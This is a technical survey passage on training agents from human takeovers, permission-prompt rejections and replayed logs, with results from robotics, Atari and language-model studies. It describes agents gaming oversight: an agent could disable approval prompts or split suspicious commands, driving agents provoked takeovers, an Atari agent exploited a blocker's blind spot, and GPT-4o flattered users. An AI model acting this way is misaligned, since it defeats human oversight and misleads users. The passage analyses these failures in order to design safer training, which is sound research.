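How the agent should respond depends on why its action didn't go ahead. If a programmer stops the agent because the laptop needs to restart, the agent should ignore the interruption when it updates its value function. If the programmer rejects a hard reset because it would destroy work, the agent should learn to choose something else next time. If the agent's own mistake has broken its tools, it should learn to avoid that mistake. It should not learn to switch off the prompts in any of these cases.

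Langlois and Everitt point out that for each kind of event that blocks or replaces an action, a developer can record either the action carried out or the action the agent chose. Recording the action carried out makes Q-learning ignore the event, while recording the agent's choice makes it treat the event as an ordinary consequence of that choice. Recording the choice works only if the event depends on what the agent would do in the current situation, and not on the rest of its policy.

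Neither way of recording suits a rejection that contains a judgment, because the agent should change its choice but not avoid the judge. One possible solution is to log both actions and keep two estimates. The first, Q_task, learns from the actions carried out and leaves out the rejections. The second is used only to choose between actions:

score(s, a) = Q_task(s, a) − b · P(rejected ∣ s, a).

With a penalty *b* of 10, the shortcut scores 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent takes the long route. Earlier steps use the highest Q_task, which is still 10, so the agent still has no reason to switch off the prompts for a net 9.

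However, this arrangement makes the agent overrate the task. If offered an alternative worth 8, it would still choose this task, which it values at 10, and earn only 6. None of the papers in this section tests this arrangement with penalties, although a recent robotics method uses a similar separation for bonuses.

### RLIF: a penalty just before the takeover

Much of the evidence on overrides comes from robots and simulated cars, where a person can take over the controls for several steps. The older way to use these takeovers is to train the policy to imitate the person's corrections, which limits it to the person's skill. A car also can't learn to drive just by imitating a safety driver's emergency braking, even when that braking prevents a crash.

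*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the timing of the takeover. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, and uses no task reward. An off-policy algorithm then learns from all the steps, whether the policy or the person was in control. With a discount of 0.99, an action that leads to a takeover ten steps later has a value of about −0.90.

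They tested the method with simulated supervisors of different skill levels. In one condition, the supervisor intervened 95% of the time when its own action was clearly better than the robot's, according to a separate value function, and 5% of the time otherwise. In the other, it intervened at random. The scores below are scaled so that 100 matches a reference expert. HG-DAgger is a method that imitates the supervisor's corrections.

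| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF, informed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

A supervisor that walked poorly but recognised bad steps trained a policy that walked as well as the reference expert. When the same supervisor took over at random, the policy walked about as badly as the supervisor. Most of the useful information was therefore in when the supervisor intervened. With a skilled supervisor, the advantage of learning from this timing can disappear, and one variant of HG-DAgger scored 113 on the walking task.

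The informed supervisors judged actions with a good value function but acted badly, which is an unusual combination. When Luo and colleagues gave them a worse value function, the trained policies got worse too. But a real operator helped a robot arm learn to fit a peg into a tight hole within 20 minutes, with a 100% success rate, and to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

RLIF makes avoiding takeovers the agent's entire goal. A simulated walker can do that only by walking well, but a coding agent could also do it by switching to a mode without approval prompts or by splitting a suspicious command into harmless-looking pieces, and RLIF would reward it for either.

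### Assigning values to the person's action and the rejected one

A takeover also shows what the person did instead. Human-AI Copilot Optimization, or HACO, uses this as a comparison. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, train a value function to rate the person's action a⁺ above the agent's rejected action a⁻ by minimising

Q(s, a⁻) − Q(s, a⁺)

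at each step of a takeover. The usual update from one step to the next, without any task reward, spreads these values to the steps where the agent drove alone.

HACO also penalizes the agent for causing a takeover. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the agent's action and the person's, each treated as a vector of steering and acceleration. It is 0 if the actions point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The penalty applies only at the first step of each takeover.

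HACO learned to drive in a simulator in about 50 minutes. One person at a steering wheel controlled 8,316 of the 30,000 steps. The policy then completed 83% of unfamiliar routes by itself, about the same as a conventional algorithm that had trained for a million steps on a hand-written reward. Training caused about 30 safety violations, compared with 2,760 for the conventional algorithm.

Removing the takeover cost reduced the success rate to zero. The agent learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, because this made the person take over and supply actions with high values. Replacing the graded cost with a flat cost of 1 also reduced the success rate to zero, because the agent stayed where it started. Li and colleagues think people often react late, so a flat cost penalises correct actions the agent takes while already recovering. They ran each variation only once, but both failures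 resemble those of Cursor's Composer, which also avoided penalties in ways its developers hadn't intended.

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, simplified the idea. Their method, PVP, fixes both values by minimising

(Q(s, a⁺) − 1)² + (Q(s, a⁻) + 1)²

and again spreads them to other steps with the usual update.

The labels +1 and −1 are values rather than rewards because Q-learning needs the next situation, s′, to learn from a reward. The rejected action never ran, so it has no next situation and can't receive a reward of −1 in the usual way, which leaves only the person's actions to reward. In a preliminary experiment that did this, the agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would stay in control and earn +1 at every step. A value label avoids this problem because it sets Q(s, a⁻) directly.

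Using fixed values also keeps the gap between them from growing without limit. In CARLA, a second driving simulator, PVP completed 73% of routes, while a version with HACO's unbounded comparison completed 27%.

The table gives results from the first simulator, this time with a keyboard.

| Method | Steps controlled by the person | Total steps | Success on new routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 4.5% |
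| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 14% |
| PVP without spreading values to other steps | 13,500 | 40,500 | 22% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 86% |

HACO's success rate is 14% here and was 83% in its original test, even though all three of HACO's developers also worked on PVP. The control device was different, and HACO had only one run with a person. The gap is a reason to distrust any ranking of these methods based on a few people.

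The spreading step can give high values to actions that lead to bad situations. If the person's action in a bad situation has a value of +1 and the discount is 0.99, the usual update gives a value of 0.99 to the action that led there. The agent learns what to do in the bad situation, but it also learns to value getting into it almost as highly as the person's correction. PVP has no penalty for takeovers to offset this. Peng and colleagues also assume that the person always demonstrates a good action, and report that poor demonstrations damage learning.

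An override at a permission prompt gives a developer both a positive and a negative label. If the programmer rejects the hard reset and saves the changes instead, saving gets +1 and the reset gets −1. A block without a replacement gives only the −1. HACO's graded cost would be harder to apply to commands, because two commands can differ by one character and have opposite effects.

### Takeovers that follow a stall

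These methods assume either that a takeover follows a bad action or that the person's action is better than the one it replaces. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) checked both assumptions against real takeovers. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 training runs totaling about 200,000 steps. The researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and used its values to judge every action.

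The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. What differed was progress over the preceding steps,

V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋ₖ),

which had levelled off or fallen. People mostly stepped in because the robot had been getting nowhere for a while.

The researchers then tried to predict takeovers in data they had set aside. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted.

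| Rule for predicting a takeover | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the observed rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The latest action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Stalled progress is the best of the three predictors, but more than four in five of its predictions were wrong, so much about when people step in remains unexplained. The participants' task was also to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. If their instructions said this, the finding partly reflects people doing as they were told.

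The corrections were often poor. From the point of a correction, reaching the goal took on average 3.16 times as many steps as it would have with the best action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations recorded in advance. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. By this measure, labelling the person's action +1 and the robot's −1 would fail to favour the better action in the other 30% to 48%. But the reference policy may undervalue workable strategies that differ from its own, and the participants had to steer with a 3D mouse.

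A value function can learn to assign RLIF's penalty to the step where a stall began, but this takes many takeovers, and until then most of the penalty falls on the last action. Penalising a command rejected at a permission prompt is safer, because the programmer judges that command before it runs. A programmer who interrupts an agent after ten minutes of failed repairs is more like the people in the robot study. The developer should log such an interruption as a judgment on the whole stretch of work and not penalise only the command that was running.

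Teegavarapu and colleagues use takeovers as hints about what to try. Q-OIL adds a small bonus to the person's actions and keeps two value functions. One learns only from the task reward, here given for completing the task. The other, which guides the policy, has the target

r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′, a′),

where γ is the discount and a′ is the policy's next action. The future part of the target comes from the task-only function, so the bonus can't spread back to the actions that led to the takeover. With a single value function, a larger bonus made the robot worse. In a toy maze, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck.

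Four people then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best, while RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. But Q-OIL learned from a task reward, which RLIF by design does not use, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. A fairer comparison is with a method that combines the same task reward with imitation of the corrections. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while that method never did. Q-OIL poured coffee beans successfully in 7 of 10 attempts, and the other method did so in 3 of 10. Coding agents often have a task reward too, such as passing tests, so a developer could treat a programmer's replacement commands in the same way.

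### A blocker trained on a person's vetoes

A supervisor's rejections can also train a separate model to do the blocking. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tried this with three Atari games. Two of the researchers watched the learning agents play in slow motion for about four and a half hours per game and blocked every move that would cause a chosen "catastrophe". In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. Each time, a safe move replaced the blocked one and the agent received a penalty.

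The researchers then trained an image classifier, the "blocker", to imitate these decisions, and it took over the supervision permanently. In Pong, only 1 in 166 observations was a catastrophe, a lower rate than the 30 rejections in the running log of 1,000. For the other two games, the researchers gave both labels equal total weight in training. They also set a low threshold for blocking, accepting that the blocker would stop some safe moves in order to let fewer catastrophes through.

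In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without a catastrophe. The Pong blocker also stopped other agents it had not been trained on, including one trained to seek the forbidden area.

Road Runner was harder. The catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, but dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of that level and score more points. An early blocker worked until about 16 million frames into training. Through trial and error, which was in effect a search for the blocker's mistakes, the agent then discovered that it could die in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker didn't detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any blocking.

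Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost of supervision as

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong this is 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. Each rejection takes longer to collect as the agent's behavior improves. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden area, it tried to enter only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days of continuous watching.

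Newer systems reduce this labour by letting software decide when to step in. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a value function to choose between leaving a robot arm in control, steering it back towards a demonstration and running a scripted plan. People intervened 0.77% of the time, compared with 54% under an earlier method, and the average success rate rose from 84% to 90%. The system also leaves the robot without help for some periods, because success with help doesn't show what the robot can do alone. The log must record whether the software or a person made each intervention, or a model trained on it will learn the software's judgments as if they were human.

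The Atari experiments also included agents that received large penalties for catastrophes but were no longer blocked, and these agents never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often a trained Pong agent still attempted the forbidden move while the blocker was active. The agent attempted it about once every 80 games while it kept learning. When they froze the network and made it always take its most probable move, the attempts stopped. During further training, the probability of a forbidden move had swung between one in a billion and three in ten. Because the agent had learned to avoid the move, its recent experience contained almost no penalties for it, and the network lost what it had learned from earlier penalties.

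## Replaying logged decisions

Replay could help an agent that forgets old penalties, as the Pong agent did, because a developer can retrain it on stored rejections as often as needed. But the number of repeats changes what a value function learns, and repeating stored rejections can make a policy much worse.

### Drawing rejections more often than they happened

Suppose programmers approved a command 90 times and rejected it 10 times, with rewards of +1 and −1. Ignoring later rewards, the command is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A developer who wants to train the value function on enough rejections might draw them from the log as often as approvals. The estimate then falls to 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and a command that programmers nearly always accept looks no better than doing nothing. The error adds up over a task, since five such commands in a row are worth 4 but their estimated total is still 0.

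To correct this, the developer multiplies each update by the label's share of the log divided by its share of the draws. Approvals get a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and rejections get 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, which brings the estimate back to 0.8.

The weights cancel the extra influence of the rejections, but the balanced draws still make learning steadier. With a step size of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.8, an ordinary approval raises the estimate by 0.02 and an ordinary rejection lowers it by 0.18. With balanced draws and weights, each approval raises it by 0.036 and each rejection lowers it by the same amount.

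Balancing approvals and rejections across the whole running log, without weights, distorts some values more than others. If each of the 30 rejections is replayed 32 times as often as each approval, a command that programmers approve 99% of the time gets a value of 0.51 instead of 0.98, and one they approve 90% of the time gets −0.56 instead of 0.8. The order of the commands stays the same, but the agent would now choose doing nothing over proposing the second command.

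### Prioritised replay

Prioritised replay, a standard method, draws surprising decisions more often. In its simplest form, the chance of drawing a decision is proportional to its error, the distance between the current estimate and the training target. When the estimate is 0.8, each approval has an error of 0.2 and each rejection an error of 1.8. The 90 approvals have a total error of 18, and so do the 10 rejections, so the method draws both kinds equally often, although nobody chose that ratio.

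It therefore needs the same weights. Without them, the estimate in the example settles at 0.5, where the method draws approvals three times as often as rejections but each approval moves the estimate only a third as far. Practical versions often apply only part of the correction at first and phase in the rest, so early estimates are biased towards the rare outcome.

Prioritised replay also replays mistaken decisions often. If a programmer rejects a harmless test run by accident and the command's value is 0.98, the rejection has an error of 1.98, and each approval has an error of 0.02. The method draws the mistaken rejection 99 times as often as any one approval, and its error never shrinks because the approvals keep the estimate high. Full weights stop this from biasing the value, but the training spent on the mistake is still wasted. In a log where most rejections concern safe commands,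 it is sensible to limit how often any one decision is drawn.

### When the log holds only approved actions

If the log contains only the commands that ran, no way of sampling from it can correct the value function's estimates for other commands. The network still produces an estimate for each of them by generalizing from similar cases.

Choosing the command with the highest estimated value then favours the largest overestimates. Suppose ten untried commands are each worth 0, and their estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.54, and it will usually exceed that of an approved command correctly estimated at 0.8. With a hundred untried commands, the highest estimate averages about 2.5. Q-learning also uses the highest estimate in its target for the previous step, so the error spreads to earlier steps in the task.

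An agent that is still acting can correct its estimate of an overrated command by trying it and getting a worse result than predicted, but an agent that learns only from a fixed log never tries it. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) calls the standard remedy "pessimism", giving low estimates where the data are sparse. Theoretical guarantees then require the log to cover only the policy that the developer wants to match, whereas without pessimism they typically require it to cover every policy the training could produce.

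Conservative Q-learning is a widely used form of pessimism. It adds a term to the usual squared error:

λ [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_logged) ].

Reducing this term lowers the values of all actions, especially the highest ones, and raises the value of the logged action. Suppose the estimates are 0.8 for an approved test run and 1.5 and 0 for two untried commands. With λ = 1, one step of size 1 on this term changes them to 1.51, 0.92 and −0.13. The squared error then moves the test run's value back towards its observed reward, but nothing raises the values of the untried commands again.

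The term in brackets equals −log π(a_logged ∣ s), where the policy π is the softmax of the values. Conservative Q-learning therefore combines ordinary value learning with imitation of the logged decisions.

That is a problem if the log also contains rejections. When a rejected hard reset is the only recorded action in a situation, the formula keeps lowering the estimate for every alternative but holds the reset's estimate near −1 or above. The alternatives eventually fall below the reset, and the agent prefers the one command the programmer is known to have rejected. A network that generalizes between situations may not lower the alternatives that far, but the developer should still apply the extra term only to approved actions. Even then, a new command that is better than anything in the log gets a low estimate.

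### Judgments that go stale

A logged decision records what happened and what a person thought of it. A hard reset would delete the same files today as it did last year in the same situation, but the programmer's opinion of it may have changed. Wiping a test database is harmless before a product launches, but it may be a disaster once the database holds customers' records. People may also judge an action relative to how the agent usually behaves, so they might now reject something they approved when the agent was a beginner.

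Logged values can become outdated even when the human judgments still hold. If the log stores only the total reward that followed each action, that total reflects the old agent's later mistakes. Q-learning avoids some of this problem by recalculating the future-reward part of each target from its current estimates.

A developer can give old decisions less weight, but rejections are already scarce. With a half-life of three months, 30 rejections spread evenly over the past year have a combined weight of only about 10. It may be better to show programmers the 30 rejected commands again and ask whether they would still reject them, which would take a few minutes.

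### Why penalties on stored answers have no lower limit

REINFORCE is the standard name for the basic policy-gradient rule. When a developer applies it to a stored log with rewards of +1 and −1, it maximises

(sum of log π over approved actions) − (sum of log π over rejected actions).

A log-probability can't exceed zero but has no lower limit, so approvals can raise this total only so far, while rejections can raise it indefinitely. Cutting a rejected command's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the total, and so does cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that continuing to lower these probabilities drives the model's scores towards minus infinity and eventually breaks the model unless something else restrains it.

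Fresh data provides that restraint automatically, because an answer that has become unlikely seldom appears in it. A stored log lacks this restraint because it keeps each answer at the frequency it had when the log was made. If the agent gave the hard reset a probability of 0.5 at that time, and training has since cut that to 0.001, replaying the log penalizes the hard reset 500 times as often as training on fresh data would.

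### How TOPR fades old penalties

Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method that Le Roux and colleagues propose, reduces each penalty as the rejected answer becomes less likely. Its update is the sum of

- r · ∇ log π(a ∣ s) for each approved action
- min( π(a ∣ s) / π_old(a ∣ s), 1 ) · r · ∇ log π(a ∣ s) for each rejected action.

For the hard reset, the ratio is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so 500 stored penalties now count as much as one fresh penalty. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper limit only if the weight on rejected answers can fall to zero, so a fixed minimum weight, however small, only delays the problem.

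The cap at 1 deals with the opposite case, in which a rejected answer has become more likely. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so if each of 200 tokens has become 5% more likely, the ratio is about 17,000. Without the cap, one rejected answer could dominate a batch.

Approved answers keep their full weight whatever their ratio. If a good command had become a hundred times less likely, weighting it by the ratio would shrink its update to a hundredth of the size when the command most needs reinforcing.

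TOPR requires the probability that the old agent gave to each action, so a developer should log that probability or keep the old model to recalculate it. The ratio corrects only for changes in the agent. If the programmer's standards have changed, an outdated rejection keeps its full weight as long as the agent still proposes the rejected command.

Le Roux and colleagues compared four methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Llama 3 8B, a small language model, first wrote 16 solutions to each of 7,473 problems, and a program scored them +1 or −1. Each method then trained the model on this fixed set in a single pass, without a separate KL penalty.

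| Method | Treatment of stored wrong answers | Result on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | Full penalty throughout | Improved at first, then collapsed into mostly unusable answers |
| PPO | No further penalty once the probability has fallen by 20% | Little progress |
| DPO | Penalty relative to a right answer | Clear improvement, but well short of TOPR |
| TOPR | Penalty fades with the probability | Highest accuracy and far fewer invalid answers |

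PPO normally collects new answers after a few updates, so this test puts it at a disadvantage, but the test resembles the situation of a developer who has only a stored log. The wrong answers were also useful. Without them, training was stable but accuracy was substantially lower.

The cap on the ratio mattered less than the fading. A version without a cap did as well as TOPR in the standard setup. It failed only when the researchers raised the share of wrong answers to 60% and loosened a separate safeguard on the size of updates. In that case, 31% of its solutions were bad by the end of training, compared with 12% for the untrained model.

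### The effective share of approvals

On fresh data, subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. On stored data, it changes the balance between approvals and rejections. With a baseline *c*, an approval counts as 1 − c and a rejection as −(1 + c). If approvals make up a share *p* of the log, their share of the total weight is

p(1 − c) / [ p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c) ].

Multiplying out the denominator gives p − pc + 1 + c − p − pc, which simplifies to 1 + (1 − 2p)c. The effective share of approvals is therefore

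p(1 − c) / [ 1 + (1 − 2p)c ].

The table applies this to the running log, where p = 0.97.

| Baseline | Weight of an approval | Weight of a rejection | Approvals that equal one rejection | Effective share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0 | – | 100% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 97% |
| 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.94 | 32 | 50% |
| 0.985 | 0.015 | 1.985 | 132 | 20% |
| 0.989 | 0.011 | 1.989 | 181 | 15% |
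| 0.993 | 0.007 | 1.993 | 285 | 10% |

Le Roux and colleagues varied the baseline on two sets of 50,000 maths solutions, one with 10% correct answers and one with 50%. On both, TOPR did best when the effective share of correct answers was around 10–20%, and accuracy dropped markedly above 50%. The same range worked best on MATH, a harder set of problems.

A developer who copied this result would make each rejection in the running log count as much as 130 to 290 approvals. The weights that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO would make it count as much as 22 to 32. The higher figures are risky here because in the TOPR experiments a program marked the answers, so nearly every "wrong" label was accurate. If most of the 30 rejections concern safe commands, a baseline of 0.989 would mainly amplify penalties on those commands. With that baseline, a command also becomes more likely at the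 start of training only if programmers approve it more than about 99.5% of the time.

Part of the benefit may also be specific to maths. One explanation Le Roux and colleagues offer is that right answers come disproportionately from easy problems, so giving them less weight shifts training towards hard ones. In a permission log, approvals aren't linked to easy problems in this way.

If a developer wants to change the balance, adding new rejections works better than raising the baseline. TOPR was slightly but consistently more accurate when the researchers reached the same effective share by sampling more wrong answers instead of raising the baseline. They also tried generating 64 solutions to each problem, keeping only the first right one and filling the rest of the training set with wrong ones. This raised accuracy on GSM8K to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. It helped less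 at the start of training on MATH, where right answers were scarce.

The baseline is also hard to tune when the log is this lopsided, because moving it from 0.985 to 0.993 halves the effective share of approvals. Setting the two weights directly is safer.

### AsymRE lowers the baseline

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, seem to recommend the opposite of what worked best for TOPR. Their method, AsymRE, sets the baseline below the average reward, which gives good answers more weight and weakens the penalties on bad ones. They tested it on a simple choice problem and on language models trained for reasoning.

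*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives a short explanation of what lowering the baseline does. If r̄ is the average reward and the developer lowers the baseline by δ, then

(r − r̄ + δ) log π = (r − r̄) log π + δ log π.

The extra term, δ log π, applies to every stored answer, whatever its reward. It trains the model to imitate the old policy, which limits how far the penalties can push the model away from it. Conservative Q-learning also adds imitation of the log. Cao and colleagues prove that a version of AsymRE with a KL penalty is a form of pessimism. In their analysis, the right δ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so with a hundred times as many prompts, δ should be a tenth as large. The proof assumes several answers to each prompt, which a permission log doesn't contain.

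AsymRE and TOPR are more compatible than they appear. AsymRE penalises a rejected answer equally hard whether or not the model still gives it, so it can protect the model only by weakening every penalty. TOPR removes the penalties on answers the model no longer gives, so it can safely keep strong penalties on the answers it still gives.

The table shows how many approvals one rejection counts as in the running log. AsymRE lowers the baseline from 0.94 to 0.44, and TOPR uses 0.989.

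| Rejected command | AsymRE | TOPR |
|---|---|---|
| As likely as when the programmer rejected it | 2.6 | 181 |
| 500 times less likely | 2.6 | 0.4 |

Le Roux and colleagues point out that lowering the baseline guarantees stability only when the baseline reaches the lowest reward. With rewards of +1 and −1, the baseline must fall to −1, where rejections have no weight.

### BAPO and ASymPO rebalance each batch

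Two other methods track the balance between good and bad answers during training. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong answers dominated the updates, partly because models write longer answers to hard problems, so wrong answers contain more tokens. PPO's limits made this worse by blocking many rewards for unlikely tokens while allowing many penalties on them.

BAPO adjusts PPO's two limits in each batch until right answers contribute at least 40% of the total. Raising the upper limit, from 1.2 to as much as 3.0, allows rewards for tokens that have already become much more likely. Raising the lower limit, from 0.6 to as much as 0.9, stops penalties for a token once its probability has fallen by as little as 10%, instead of 40%.

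A model with 7 billion parameters scored 70.8 on the AIME 2024 maths competition after training with BAPO and 69.2 with GRPO. On AIME 2025, the scores were 62.5 and 59.2. For a model with 32 billion parameters, BAPO scored 2.5 points higher than GRPO on AIME 2024 and 1.2 points higher on AIME 2025. Each competition has only 30 problems, so these gains are modest. BAPO would make no difference to the running log, where approvals already contribute 97% of the total before subtracting the average reward and 50% after.

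BAPO compares old and new probabilities one token at a time, so it misses some changes. Suppose the agent now rarely writes "reset", but when it does, it is as likely as before to add "hard". The ratio for "hard" is 1, so the token gets a full penalty even though the command has nearly disappeared. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, show that the exact correction multiplies the ratios of all the tokens so far. Because that product is unstable for long answers, they multiply each token's ratio by the smallest earlier one instead. In their experiments, a delay of two training steps between generating answers and using them made GRPO's rewards lower and much more erratic.

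*ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids old probabilities altogether. It divides each answer's update by the average of −log π over the answer's tokens, under the current model. If this average is 0.5 for a right answer and 5 for a wrong answer that has become unlikely, the right answer gets a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2 and the wrong one gets 1 / 5 = 0.2. Making each token of the wrong answer another hundred times less likely only roughly halves its weight, so the method slows the fall in that answer's probability but sets no limit on it.

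Liu and colleagues also tried giving every below-average answer a fixed weight of 0.2. They trained three models on maths problems with slightly outdated answers. The table gives the average accuracy on six tests.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| GRPO, using old probabilities | 37.5 | 30.8 | 45.5 |
| Fixed weight of 0.2 | 36.4 | 29.6 | 45.5 |
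| ASymPO | 37.0 | 31.7 | 45.1 |

ASymPO beat GRPO only on the Llama model, and that lead came entirely from one small test, AIME 2024. The fixed weight did almost as well, although the TOPR analysis implies that it must eventually fail on stored data. It probably held up because these runs kept generating new answers, so no wrong answer stayed in training long enough to cause this failure.

The methods also differ in what they require from the log.

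| Method | Old probabilities needed? | Several answers per prompt needed? | Penalty on an abandoned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPR | Yes | No | Fades to zero |
| AsymRE | No | No, if one baseline serves the whole log | Weaker from the start, but never fades |
| BAPO | Yes, for each token | Yes, as tested with GRPO | Stops at an adjustable limit |
| ASymPO | No | Yes | Fades slowly |

TOPR suits the permission log best if the developer still has the old probabilities, and AsymRE is the fallback if they are lost. The language-model experiments detailed here for these four methods all used programs to mark the answers, so they don't show how well the methods cope with mistaken human rejections.

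### Stored and fresh data fail in opposite ways

Penalties can make training unstable, depending on where the data come from. In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) trained a small model on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic. They altered the copy of the model that generated the answers so that it differed slightly from the copy being trained.

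When the copy of the model that generated the answers never changed, training was stable only if right answers earned +1 and wrong answers earned 0. When that copy was refreshed after each training step, those rewards were the least stable choice. The most stable choice was then to subtract each group's average reward from the reward of every answer in the group, which gives wrong answers a negative score.

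The failure on stored data is the familiar one, because penalties have no lower limit. To explain the failure on fresh data, Marek and Ryabinin split the average update into two parts:

average reward × average of ∇ log π + covariance of the reward and ∇ log π.

The covariance contains the information about which answers were better. The other part, called drift, is zero when the model in training matches the copy that generated the answers. When they differ, a positive average reward pulls the model towards that copy. This is harmless imitation if the copy is fixed, but if the developer keeps replacing it with a slightly distorted version of the newest model, the distortions compound.

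With rewards of +1 and −1, the permission log's average reward is 0.94, so replaying it without a baseline mostly trains the agent to imitate its earlier behavior. Subtracting 0.94 from each reward removes most of this effect but puts no limit on the penalties. For a fixed log, it is safer to leave rejections out of the policy update or to taper their effect, as TOPR does. A system such as Cursor's, which collects new decisions every few hours, can use penalties more freely.

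Marek and Ryabinin propose score centering, which removes the drift by subtracting the average gradient at each token. It requires the generating model's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, and 128 were enough. The Countdown comparison of rewards is a small, artificial test, but they also tried the method on models of up to 30 billion parameters. Score centering matched or beat corrections based on probability ratios when the mismatch came from running the generating copy at lower numerical precision.

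### Replaying an entire training run

In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems for 1,000 steps and saved every answer and reward. To test replay, they then returned to the starting model and repeated the same updates on the same data in the same order. With exact arithmetic, this would have reproduced the original run.

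The replayed model improved briefly and then collapsed, with its accuracy on a set of maths problems near zero by step 100. Correcting each token with a capped probability ratio delayed the collapse until about step 600. Small numerical differences may have started the problem. Once the replayed model differed from the original, the baseline pushed it further away from the model that had generated the answers, whereas in the original run that push averaged out to zero. In a separate test with a smaller model, score centering reduced the divergence, but the replayed model still eventually fell behind.

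Sheng and colleagues got a simpler kind of replay to work by ignoring the rewards and training the model to imitate every stored answer, right or wrong, with one update per batch. On four tests, its accuracy stayed within 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points of the original run's on average. Imitation pulls the model back towards the source of the data whenever it strays, while the baseline in the failed replay pushed it away.

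Imitating the logged answers, including wrong ones, could still help because the rewards had already shaped which answers appeared in each batch. The original model had improved throughout the run, so each batch came from a slightly better model than the last. Order mattered for the same reason. When the researchers replayed the batches backwards, accuracy rose from about 57% to 70% within 100 steps, as the model imitated the best answers first, and then fell back to about 57%. Shuffled batches gave a result in between.

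The early batches were often unnecessary. Training repeatedly on only the last batch brought Qwen3-1.7B to within one percentage point of the original run's final performance on three tests. The smaller model needed about the last 50 batches to get that close.

A permission log from one unchanged version of an agent contains no such improvement. Imitating all 1,000 actions would reproduce the old agent, including the 3% of commands that the programmer rejected. If the log spans several versions, each trained on feedback about the one before, the newest version's approved actions are the best ones to imitate. Adding approved actions from much older versions could bring back habits that later training had removed.

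## Detecting the failures that follow when one kind of feedback dominates

When one kind of feedback dominates, the training reward can keep rising while the model gets worse, so developers need other ways to detect the decline. A model trained mainly for approval may flatter its users, and one trained mainly on rejections or examples of refusing may refuse harmless requests.

### How OpenAI missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o

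On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update included fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers those ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably increased the sycophancy further.

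Each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose a frank answer beats a flattering one by 0.10 in total reward, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.04. The frank answer still leads by 0.06 after any one change, but after all three it trails by 0.02, and training starts to favour flattery.

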